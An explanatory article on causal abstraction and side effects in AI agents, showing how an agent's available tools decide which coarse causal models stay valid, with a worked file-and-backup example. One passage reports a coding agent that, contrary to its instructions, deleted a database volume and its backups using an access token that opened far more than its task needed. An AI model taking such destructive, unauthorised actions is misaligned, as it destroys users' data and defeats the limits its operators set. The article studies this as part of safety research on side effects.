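# How an Agent's Available Actions Shape Its Causal Model and the Side Effects It Notices

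## Actions, causal models and side effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and acts on it to pursue a goal. To act well, it needs at least a rough idea of what its actions lead to. A causal model is one way to represent this idea, using a set of variables and a rule for how each variable's value depends on the others. Most environments admit many causal models, at different levels of detail. A litre of gas holds roughly 10²² molecules, each with its own motion, but an engineer can work with just temperature and pressure. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) use this example to ask when a detailed model and a coarse one agree about the effects of interfering with a system.

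Does the right level of detail also depend on who is acting? Two agents with different available actions might model the same world with different causes and effects, and so overlook different damage.

In a toy example from *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022), two people who can take different actions on the same system reach opposite conclusions about cause and effect. The system has four quantities, X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂. Y₁ copies X₁, X₂ copies Y₂, and there are no other connections. Suppose that people talk only about the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. One person can adjust only X₁ and Y₁. Raising X₁ also raises Y₁, so both averages go up, while raising Y₁ moves only the Y average. This person concludes that X causes Y. The other person can adjust only X₂ and Y₂. Raising Y₂ moves both averages, while raising X₂ moves only the X average, so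 this person concludes that Y causes X. Neither has made a mistake. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the direction of causation between the averages is "not a property of the system alone" and depends on which actions are available.

In the toy case, the available actions change only how each person summarizes the causal relations among the four quantities. The relations themselves are the same for both people, and anyone who could adjust all four quantities separately would find them. Similarly, in ordinary talk people treat a physical quantity and the reading on a very good instrument as one thing. They have a reason to separate the two only once somebody can change the reading without changing the quantity.

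The worry about damage is that if a summary leaves something out, its predictions may not show that thing being destroyed. Whether real agents work with such summaries is a separate and harder question.

### Definitions

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use, an MDP has five parts:

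- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s
- a reward r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A tool is an operation outside a language model that the model can call, such as a file command, and each new tool enlarges the action set A. Because A is part of the MDP's definition, an agent with a new tool faces a new MDP even if nothing else has changed.

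A state in an MDP is a bare label, and the transition probabilities do not show which part of the state depends on which. For that one needs variables. A structural causal model, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it, has background variables U, whose values come from outside the model with given probabilities, and inside variables V. Each inside variable has its own rule,

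Vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the inside variables that Vᵢ depends on directly and uᵢ for its share of the background. Any standard reinforcement learning environment fits this form, MDPs included. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the line between inside and background is "agent-specific". A patient's DNA is background to a physician who cannot read it, and another physician may have it in the chart.

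An intervention replaces one of these rules and leaves the others alone. The simplest kind, do(X = x), fixes a variable at a value. Bareinboim and colleagues use the example of a small clinic to show why intervening differs from observing. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover if it is below 0.3 (the example leaves the size of this gap open; 0.1 is a convenient choice). In the clinic's records, treatment 0 looks useless because none of its patients recover, compared with 37.5% on treatment 1. But if an agent sets the treatment regardless of age, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 30% with treatment 1.

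*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) distinguishes actions, which happen in the world, from interventions, which happen in a model. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The intervention "bulb 1 is dark" could represent flipping a switch or unscrewing the bulb. If the switch is out of reach and the window has no curtains, the only interventions with a counterpart in the world are those that darken one bulb or both, and Rubenstein and colleagues include only those interventions in the model. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that some interventions correspond to no explicit action. People can reason about the tides without the moon, for example, though nobody can remove it. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) therefore starts from actions, treating each as a transformation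 of the whole state. He objects that existing frameworks give no guidance on which transformations count as interventions or which variables to choose.

A coarse-graining map, τ, takes each detailed state to a coarser description. For example, total cholesterol is given by τ(LDL, HDL) = LDL + HDL, the sum of two kinds of cholesterol in the blood. Rubenstein and colleagues recall that when researchers treated this sum as a cause, some dietary trials found that raising it led to more heart disease and others found the opposite. The results differed because LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, and a diet can raise the total through either.

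A representation is also a summary, but one that an agent or a penalty computes and uses. The encoder φ maps an observation o to its representation z = φ(o). In Cohen's example, a robot arm handles dominoes, which could be described in endless physical detail, though normally all that matters is whether each one falls and which way. Someone comparing two models chooses τ explicitly, whereas an agent's encoder is usually learned in training, and finding out what information it keeps takes work.

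A side effect is a change that the agent causes and its task did not require. The usual example is an agent knocking over a vase in its path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem for machine learning, points out that a designer who anticipates this can attach a negative reward to knocking over the vase. The designer cannot do the same for side effects they did not think of. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette, which is just as irreversible but required by the task. A common remedy is to subtract a side-effect penalty β·d(s; s′) from the reward, where d measures how far the actual state s is from a baseline state s′ and β sets the penalty's weight.

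Two papers give different reasons for treating unneeded changes as bad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that such changes are likely to be harmful on average because the environment's original state may already reflect what people want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that they matter because someone may want the agent to do other tasks later in the same environment. The designer then has to describe possible future tasks, but doesn't have to list forbidden changes. These reasons can lead to different judgments, since breaking a vase may upset its owner but interfere with few later tasks.

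### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that an agent's actions determine its causal model, and so the side effects it notices, contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One question is whether a coarse model is valid, meaning that it returns the same answers as a detailed model for a given set of interventions. This can be settled mathematically, without building an agent. The answer depends on which interventions are in the set. For example, total cholesterol would have served well enough if every diet in the cholesterol trials had worked through LDL alone. For this reason, *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines its basic notion of abstraction relative to the interventions allowed at each level.

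A separate question is which model a particular agent learns. Theorems about validity don't settle this, because training may leave an agent with more detail than its actions call for, perhaps because it has read about things it cannot act on, or with less. People often have less. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes them as frequently relying on incomplete, approximate causal models that still guide behaviour usefully. Finding out what an agent has learned requires experiments, which need careful design because it is easy to confound what a learner does with how it represents the result. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) separates the two with a causal-learning task in which human participants and artificial agents choose how finely to represent the effects of their interventions. They make this choice separately from the interventions, which change the environment but not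 the representation.

A penalty registers an effect if its value changes when the effect occurs, which depends on the formula and on the variables the designer feeds into it. Krakovna and colleagues examine a penalty based on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. This is true even though the states of the MDP distinguish all hundred vases and an agent could predict the fate of each without error.

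The word "notice" obscures the difference between the last two claims. It can also mean either observing an effect or recognising it as a side effect, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) treats as separate. A robot may see the scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that scratches are unwelcome.

Conflating these claims leads to mistaken inferences. A proof that a coarse model is valid for an agent's actions does not show that the agent has discarded the finer detail. Similarly, a penalty of zero does not show that the agent failed to foresee the damage, since it may have foreseen the damage but had no reason to avoid it.

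### The file and its backup

The example that follows is an illustration made for this text, small enough to compute by hand. Its numbers describe no real disk.

An agent looks after one file. P is 1 if the file's primary copy exists and 0 if it does not, and B records the same for the backup. Both exist at the start, so the state (P, B) is (1, 1). Each month the agent uses one of its tools. Then, with probability 0.1, the disk fails, and the system restores the file from the backup. The outcome Y is 1 if the file opens next month and 0 if it does not. Let D be 1 when the disk fails and 0 otherwise. Then

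Y = P if D = 0, and Y = B if D = 1.

In causal model terms, D is a background variable, which no tool affects, and P, B and Y are inside the model. In MDP terms, the pairs (P, B) are the states and the tools are the actions.

The agent has one of three tool sets. Tool set 1 lets it do nothing or delete both copies. Tool set 2 adds the option to prune the backup, and tool set 3 also adds the option to copy the primary to the backup.

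| Tool | State afterwards | Tool sets that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (P, B) | 1, 2, 3 |
| Delete both copies | (0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| Prune the backup | (P, 0) | 2, 3 |
| Copy the primary to the backup | (P, P) | 3 |

A single command that removes a file together with its backup has a close real counterpart at the cloud host Railway. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume, the unit of storage that holds a customer's data, deletes all of that volume's backups. It also explains how to create and delete backups by hand, and these actions correspond roughly to the other two tools.

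According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during routine work for the software company PocketOS. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume that held both the production database and its backups, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

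Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab gives the company's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account, so it could take actions far beyond those its task required. The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab suggests that agents often have no model, or a wrong one, of what such a call affects. That may be right, but the incident cannot establish it, because an agent that knew exactly what the volume contained could have sent the same command.

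The coarse model of the file replaces the pair (P, B) with one variable, F, which records whether the file opens now. The coarse-graining map is F = τ(P, B) = P. It sends both (1, 1) and (1, 0) to F = 1, just as a user who opens the file today learns nothing about the backup.

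## Finding the causal variables that a set of actions supports

In the file example, the agent's tool set determines whether F can replace P and B. Rubenstein and colleagues devised an exact test for such questions, and Cohen later stated a similar test directly in terms of actions.

### The exact test

Rubenstein and colleagues include a list of allowed interventions in their definition of a causal model. The usual definition has no such list because it permits every intervention.

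The test compares a detailed model with a coarse one using two maps. One is the coarse-graining map τ. The other, ω, takes each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the coarse one. Let μ(i) be the probability distribution over detailed states after intervention i, and let ν(j) be the distribution over coarse states after intervention j. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

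τ(μ(i)) = ν(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

Here τ(μ(i)) gives each coarse state the total probability of the detailed states it summarizes. The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing, and the right side is the result of translating the intervention and then applying it to the coarse model. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two sides must also match when nobody intervenes.

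The map ω must be surjective, which means that every intervention on the coarse model corresponds to at least one on the detailed model. Otherwise, the coarse model could include interventions that nobody can carry out. The map must also preserve order. If one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, the same must hold for their coarse versions. For example, suppose that X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies at random, and a coarse model tracks only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second intervention extends the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model "set the sum to 0" contradicts "set the sum to 1", even though all the probabilities match.

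The room with two light bulbs shows why the list of interventions is part of the model. Suppose that each bulb is lit with probability ½, independently of the other, and that a coarse model, not in the original paper, records only whether any bulb is lit. Without intervention, at least one bulb is lit with probability ¾. Removing both bulbs lowers this probability to 0, which the coarse model can represent by setting its variable to 0. Removing just one bulb lowers it to ½, which the coarse model can't represent, because leaving its variable alone gives ¾ and fixing it gives 0 or 1. The coarse model is therefore valid for someone who can only remove both bulbs together, but not for someone who can remove just one.

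Rubenstein and colleagues point out that the coarse models in their own theorems would also stop being exact under larger sets of interventions. One theorem shows that if every input contributes the same total amount to a group of outputs, the average input is a valid cause of the average output, provided that people always set all the inputs at once. This fails if someone can set a single input, because the other inputs keep varying and the average is not fixed. Another theorem shows that in a model without causal loops, a modeller can drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets and treat its influence as background noise.

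Total cholesterol fails the test when two diets are available. Suppose each extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk of heart disease by 0.1 percentage points and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by the same amount. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 50 | 170 | 10% |
| LDL diet | 150 | 50 | 200 | 13% |
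| HDL diet | 120 | 80 | 200 | 7% |

A model whose only cause is total cholesterol treats both diets as the same intervention, do(total = 200), so it cannot predict both the 13% risk under the LDL diet and the 7% risk under the HDL diet. If only the LDL diet exists, the rule "risk = 10% plus 0.1 points for each unit of total cholesterol above 170" is exactly right. If only the HDL diet exists, the correct rule subtracts the 0.1 points instead of adding them. Two clinics that each offer a different one of these diets could therefore disagree about whether higher total cholesterol raises or lowers risk, without either making a wrong prediction about its own patients.

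Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. Researchers usually assume the condition holds, but it is hard to verify because they rarely know the true detailed model. Xia and Bareinboim add that compressing data without considering the condition is likely to violate it.

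### Acting and summarizing

Let a(s) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In the framework of Cohen, the agent's coarse model has its own version of the action, a′, which works on summaries. For the coarse model to be accurate, it must satisfy

τ(a(s)) = a′(τ(s))

for every action a and every state s to which the model is supposed to apply. In other words, acting and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing and then acting. After the agent acts, some process produces an outcome, such as a row of dominoes falling, and the model must also predict this outcome correctly from the summary. The condition is close to bisimulation, a notion from computer science that groups states if they behave alike under every action.

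We only need to check the equation for single actions. If it holds for a and for b, then τ(b(a(s))) = b′(τ(a(s))) = b′(a′(τ(s))), so it also holds for doing a and then b. Repeating this argument shows that it holds for any longer sequence.

Starting from actions also removes the ambiguity in the cholesterol case. "Raise total cholesterol to 200" is not an action in Cohen's sense because it does not specify what happens to LDL and HDL, whereas each diet does. However, someone must describe what an action does to the detailed state, which Cohen concedes is impractical in most scientific uses of causal models. This is easier for software tools, because an engineer can often read their effects from the code.

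### Why a new action can only rule models out

Suppose an agent starts in a known state and has a set of actions A. A summary τ is valid for A if, in every state the agent can reach using A, Cohen's equation holds for every action in A and τ gives the right probabilities for the outcome. Adding an action to A gives a larger set A⁺.

1. Every action in A is also in A⁺, and every state that the agent can reach using A is one that it can reach using A⁺.
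2. So every equation that τ must satisfy to be valid for A is also one that it must satisfy to be valid for A⁺.
3. So if τ is valid for A⁺, it is valid for A. Equivalently, if τ fails for A, it also fails for A⁺.

The new action can therefore rule out summaries that were valid but cannot add new ones. The same argument works for exact transformations, since allowing more interventions adds equalities to satisfy. At least one valid summary always remains, because the detailed model is a valid summary of itself. The coarsest valid model either stays the same or becomes more detailed.

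The proof covers only additions. If an update replaces one tool with another, or changes what an existing command does, a summary that was invalid may become valid.

### Testing the file model

For an agent with a small number of states, these ideas give a procedure:

1. List the agent's actions, including its tools, and its starting state.
2. Choose the outcomes that the model has to predict.
3. Work out which states the agent can reach.
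4. Propose a summary τ. For each pair of reachable states with the same summary, check that both give the same outcome probabilities, and that each action takes both to states with the same summary.
5. If a pair fails, give its two states different summaries and repeat step 4.

The procedure always ends, at worst with a separate summary for every state. Step 2 matters as much as the list of actions, because with no outcome to predict, a model that gives every state the same summary would pass. If the outcome were whether the file opens today, F would pass under all three tool sets, but the relevant outcome here is Y, whether the file opens next month.

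Under tool set 1, the agent can reach only (1, 1) and (0, 0). These have different values of F, so there are no pairs to check. The file will certainly open next month if F = 1 and certainly won't if F = 0. F predicts Y exactly, even though B is part of the mechanism, because no available action makes B and P differ.

Tool set 2 adds pruning, which makes the state (1, 0) reachable. Both (1, 1) and (1, 0) have F = 1, and each tool has the same effect on F from either state. Doing nothing and pruning leave F at 1, and deleting both copies takes it to 0. But the file opens next month with probability 1 from (1, 1) and only 0.9 from (1, 0), because there is no backup if the disk fails. F therefore fails the test, and the model must include B. An agent that kept using only F would see no difference between pruning the backup and doing nothing.

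| Tool set | States with F = 1 | Probability that Y = 1 | Is F valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 or 0.9 | No |
| 3 | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 or 0.9 | No |

The agent does not yet need a separate variable for B. The number of copies, P + B, is 2, 1 or 0 in the three reachable states and passes the test under tool sets 2 and 3. If the agent also gained a tool that deleted only the primary, it could reach (0, 1), where the file opens next month only if the disk fails and the system restores it. A count of 1 could then mean a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 that the file opens, so the count would fail the test and the agent would need P and B as separate variables.

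Some new tools leave F valid. For example, an agent with tool set 1 could also be allowed to copy the primary to the backup, but this would change nothing because the two copies already match in both states it can reach. A tool's effect depends on which states the agent can reach with its other tools, so a reviewer cannot judge a tool in isolation. The starting state also matters. If backups sometimes expired on their own, (1, 0) could occur under tool set 1, and F would fail from the beginning.

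### Stricter definitions of abstraction

Passing the exact test means little when few interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* demonstrates this with two unrelated models. If their background variables are fixed and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, each model has one possible state, and τ can map everything to the other's. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other under the 2017 definition. *Neural Causal Abstractions* describes further cases, including one where the coarse model passes despite having lost a causal link.

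*Abstracting Causal Models* proposes a series of stricter definitions. A uniform transformation must work for every probability distribution over the background variables, which excludes the pair of unrelated models. But ω is still a free choice, and some choices hide real differences between models. For example, two models might each describe two switches. In the first, switch 1 controls switch 2, and the only allowed intervention is to set switch 1. In the second, the switches are independent, and the only allowed intervention is to set both to the same value. The switches always match after an intervention, so each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other if ω translates "set switch 1" as "set both switches", even though switch 1 controls switch 2 only in the first model.

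The next definition, τ-abstraction, therefore derives ω from τ, which means translating a detailed intervention according to which coarse states remain possible after it. The definition also requires τ to map at least one detailed state to each coarse state.

Suppose a moving object has a velocity, a height and a mass, and a coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting just the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since the velocity and height could be anything, so the derived ω translates this intervention as doing nothing. But for an object with a velocity and height of 1, raising the mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies. The coarse model would have to predict different energies for the same non-intervention, so it fails. If people can only set all three quantities together, the coarse model is a valid τ-abstraction. Pruning the backup makes F fail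 for the same reason. It leaves both values of F possible, so ω translates it as doing nothing, yet it changes the probability that the file will open.

A strong abstraction has to work for all the interventions that τ can translate, whether or not anyone can carry them out, and these must cover every intervention on the coarse model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as the "vanilla" case. This requirement is too strict for judging a particular agent, since F would fail it even under tool set 1. But a strong abstraction remains valid when the agent gains a new tool, as long as τ can translate what the tool does.

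Some actions have no counterpart in a coarser model. In another example from *Abstracting Causal Models*, a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that tracks only the three group totals and the winner is valid, because the advertisements affect the groups as wholes. If the campaign could also fix one person's vote, no intervention on the group totals would match that action, because it would shift the total for that person's group without setting it to a definite value.

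### Models that are nearly right

Few coarse models are exact. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about real gases but still useful to engineers. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure how wrong a coarse model is. For each allowed intervention, they compute the average distance between the coarse model's prediction and the detailed model's outcome, which τ translates into the coarse variables. The coarse model's error is the largest of these averages.

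In the file example, the coarse model is "Y = F", and the distance is 1 if the model is wrong about Y and 0 if it is right. The model's error is 0 under tool set 1 but 0.1 under tool set 2, because after pruning it is wrong whenever the disk fails. If F = 1 instead meant a 95% chance that the file opens, the largest gap between predicted and true probabilities would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, but the model would also be wrong when the agent does nothing.

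As with exact validity, adding an action can't improve a given coarse model's worst-case error, because the maximum is then taken over more interventions. Refitting the model can't bring the error below what was achievable before, because the refitted model would have had an error at least as low without the new action. The size of the error depends on the choice of distance, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the user. For example, F has no error under a distance that gives Y no weight.

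The worst case can be too strict. People who set a thermostat to 70°F don't worry that one corner of the room might be scorching and the rest freezing, even though the average could still be 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a variant that weights each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the coarse one. But with this variant, a new action can make a coarse model look better. Suppose an agent keeps F at 1 by doing nothing half the time and pruning the other half, which gives an average error of 0.05. If it gains the copy tool and uses all three options equally often, the average error falls to about 0.033, although the agent can still destroy the backup just as easily. The worst case is the safer measure for side effects because the damaging action may be one that the agent rarely takes.

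Other methods also average over the details that a coarse variable leaves out. Xia and Bareinboim treat the lost detail as randomness and illustrate the problem with insurance. There are two cheap plans, a good one that leads to an approved claim with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. One company sells the good plan four times as often as the bad one, and another does the reverse, so a cheap plan pays out 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. These averages describe customers who take whichever cheap plan the company offers. A customer who can pick the plan can get a 90% chance of approval, but this can't be seen from the coarse variable "cheap", which doesn't distinguish the two plans.

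Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, usually give equal weight to all the detailed interventions that share a coarse value. In the cholesterol example, this would average the 13% and 7% risks to 10%, the same as with no diet, so that cholesterol appears not to matter. Their method does not take the coarse variable as given, however. It looks for a coarse variable T of the detailed variables X that minimizes

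I(X; T) − β · I_c(Y | do(T)),

where I(X; T) is the amount of information that T keeps about X, and I_c(Y | do(T)) is how much setting T reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A small β favours a simple variable, and a large β favours one that gives more control over the outcome. For the file, pruning changes the outcome only when the disk fails, so it would take a fairly large β to make B worth keeping.

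The choice of error measure can also change which coarse model ranks best. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) found this when they compared four measures in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*. One of them, interventional consistency, measures how closely the two models agree once τ has summarized the detailed result. Another, interventional information loss, measures how well someone could reconstruct the detailed result from the coarse one. Consistency alone can favor a useless model. In one of their examples, a model in which smoking affects health has a consistency error of about 0.385, whereas a model with a single possible value, which carries no information, has an error of 0.

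In a simulation, Zennaro and colleagues used each of these two measures to choose a coarse model of smoking and health. The model with the best consistency closely matched the detailed model's health index for non-smokers, at 0.600 against 0.607. The model with the least information loss matched less closely, at 0.498 against 0.413. But when they fed the coarse results back into the detailed model to predict car accidents among smokers, the model with the least information loss gave the better estimate. It gave a probability of 0.680, compared with 0.341 for the model with the best consistency and a true value of 0.766.

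The choice of test interventions mattered too. The task was to predict lung cancer after changes to people's environment. A coarse model chosen for its accuracy on the relevant interventions was off by about 0.15 on average, while one chosen for its accuracy on a broader set was off by about 0.25, because it was a compromise among many interventions. Testing a model against actions the agent cannot take can therefore lead to a model that is less accurate for the actions it can take. But a model tuned only to the agent's current tools may predict poorly when the agent gets a new one.

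Even an exact coarse model can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) proves this for problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.6 and a risky action yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the safe action is better on average. A coarse model may keep the three outcomes distinct, in the right order and with the right probabilities, but value the middle one at 0.4. The risky action, which averages 0.5, then looks better. Validity in the sense of Rubenstein and Cohen concerns what will happen, so a separate check is needed to establish that the coarse model also preserves how good each outcome is.

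### From small examples to real systems

The file has four states, and a person can check them all. For larger systems, a tester has to sample interventions and compare the results. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, assembled ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, deliberately broke some of the explanations, and checked whether more than thirty measures could be used to distinguish the valid ones from the broken ones. Measures that only compared observations were unreliable, because different mechanisms can produce the same data. The only measures that worked were causal ones that also intervened on the variables the explanation leaves out. A new measure that does this passed every test and can converge after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

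In the file example, B is the variable that F leaves out. A tester who follows this advice would delete the backup alone, see the probability of opening the file drop to 0.9, and reject F. This is too strict for an agent with tool set 1, which cannot delete the backup alone, but the result helps show which new tools would make F invalid. A reviewer could run the test twice, once with the agent's own actions and once with interventions on the omitted variables, and use any differences to identify tools to be wary of.

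None of these tests shows which model an agent has learned, and neither does training the agent to predict the effects of its actions. *QCC-WM* (2026) presents a system that learns coarse variables for predicting these effects, but notes that including actions as input does not guarantee that the learned variables are the real causal ones.

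## Deciding which actions count as interventions

F failed the test under tool set 2 because pruning the backup made the file less likely to open, while the coarse model predicted no change. This result depended on translating pruning as "do nothing" in the coarse model. Someone who wanted to keep F could translate pruning differently without violating the mathematics of causal models. Testing a model therefore requires a dictionary that translates actions in the world into interventions in the model, and the result can depend on which dictionary is chosen.

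In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He knows that no hidden factor affects both, but not which one causes the other. Sofia is sure A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution.

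Omar tries something, but B still varies. He tries something else, and now B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

Sofia accepts an action as "setting B to 5" only if A's distribution stays the same, which is what she predicted. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same. They would predict that setting B to 5 gives A an average of 2.5, which is A's average when B is 5 in Omar's original data. They would then dismiss the third attempt for disturbing A and wait for an action that produced 2.5. But if we accept every action that makes B equal 5, Omar's second attempt would refute Sofia's model even if A does cause B.

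### What the dictionary connects

Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things that people easily confuse when they talk about interventions:

- The data-generating process consists of a set of actions, including leaving the system alone, and the distribution of raw measurements that follows each action.
- The representation is a set of variables computed from those measurements.
- The model is a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of causes and effects without loops, plus a rule that gives each variable's probabilities from its direct causes.
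- The interpretation is the dictionary. It lists which of the model's interventions each action carries out, if any.

A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are correct for every action the interpretation translates. In the file example, the tools and their effects on the disk are the process, F and Y are the representation, and "Y = F" is the model.

Even with the map ω in the exact test, someone still has to decide which actions carry out the interventions on the detailed model. A third, more detailed model would raise the same question again. Jørgensen and colleagues call this an infinite regress and think it rarely stops naturally. One exception is an artificial neural network, where it is clear what intervening on a neuron's activation means. The file example also avoids the regress, because the table of tools defines each tool by what it does to P and B.

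### Why the obvious dictionary is circular

The obvious dictionary copies the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on some variables if it gives those variables the intended probabilities, does not change the rules for any other variable, and creates no dependence that the graph rules out. This matches how people think about local changes. In an example from *Causality in the human niche*, turning on a hose wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

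But an action meets these conditions exactly when its result equals the model's prediction. Under this dictionary, which Sofia was using, an action with a different result counts as some other intervention. Every model that fits the data from the undisturbed system is then valid, and no experiment can refute it.

Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether a better dictionary could meet four reasonable requirements:

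- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- **D4.** An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out does not count as any intervention.

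They prove that a dictionary that meets all four must agree with the circular one on every action that changes the variables' distribution. Suppose such an action, a, counts as intervention d.

1. By D4, the result of a fits the graph. Some intervention b therefore predicts this result exactly, though b may have to rewrite the rule for every variable.
2. Add b to the list of interventions. By D1, a counts as b, and by D3, it still counts as d.
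3. By D2, b and d must predict the same result. The prediction for d was therefore correct.

The argument works for any a and d, so the model can never make a wrong prediction. The weak point is b, which the modeller can invent after seeing the result.

Scientists do refute causal models, so they must be using narrower dictionaries, often without writing them down. For example, when a model has no arrow from a treatment to an outcome, many researchers take this to mean that no randomized trial of the treatment would find a difference in the outcome. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out that there may be no conceivable way to randomize some variables, such as race. Researchers working on language models have few established conventions. Jørgensen and colleagues note that developers could try to make a model more honest through several kinds of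 training, and researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

### Five ways out and their costs

Each of the following dictionaries fails to meet at least one of the four requirements and allows some experiment to refute a model. Their names are informal.

| Dictionary | Gives up | What counts as an intervention | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect only | D1 | Only changes that cut a variable off from its causes | Fails sensible models if an action cuts off one variable and partly changes another |
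| Single variable | D2 | Any action that changes a variable in the stated way, even if it also changes others | Fails sensible models if an action changes several variables |
| Simplest action | D1, D2 | Only the simplest action that the single-variable dictionary accepts | Someone must define "simplest" |
| Ranked list | D3 | An exact match if there is one, and otherwise the top acceptable entry on a fixed list | Listing another intervention can change what an action counts as |
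| New dependencies allowed | D4 | The same as the circular dictionary, but without the ban on new dependencies | Cannot refute a graph that connects every pair of variables |

Jørgensen and colleagues use total cholesterol to show how an action can refute a model under the perfect-only dictionary. In their simplified version, a patient's heart disease score is on average twice their LDL, minus their HDL. In the undisturbed data, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra 0.5 on the score, so a model in which the total causes heart disease predicts that raising the total by 1 will add 0.5. But an action that raises LDL by 1 adds 2. Under the perfect-only dictionary, this action counts as an intervention on the total, so it refutes the model, even if the tester doesn't know that the total has two parts. Under the circular dictionary, the same action counts as changing both cholesterol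 and heart disease directly, so it doesn't refute the model.

The single-variable dictionary can get the direction of causation wrong. In one example, Z₁ causes Z₂, but every available action changes both variables, tuned so that the results look just like interventions on one variable at a time in a model where Z₂ causes Z₁. Under this dictionary, the reversed model is therefore accepted and the original is rejected.

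The simplest-action dictionary is closer to how people plan experiments. Suppose someone wants to know how a week of smoking would affect their heart, and a study pays people to smoke for a week. If the participants also start exercising to offset the harm, the study no longer answers the question, because they could have taken up smoking more simply, without changing how much they exercise.

But simplicity can be hard to define. In another example, a figure can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. The nearest left position gives a reward of −1, and the other two give +1. A coarse model that records only the side predicts a 2/3 chance of +1 for going left. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the figure then always ends up at the nearest position and gets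 −1.

This dictionary also breaks the rule that a new action can only rule models out, because the rule assumes that the old actions' translations stay the same. Suppose simplicity means the fewest steps, and the figure gains a shuttle for each side that takes it to a random position there in one step. The shuttles become the simplest way to choose a side, so the coarse model now passes. But the figure can still walk to the position that always gives −1. This is a serious weakness for judging side effects, because a convenient new tool could hide a harmful action that is still available.

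Jørgensen and colleagues include the ranked list to show that the other requirements do not imply D3. They do not expect the list to be useful. Allowing new dependencies helps little with a two-variable model like that of F and Y, because its only possible arrow is already there.

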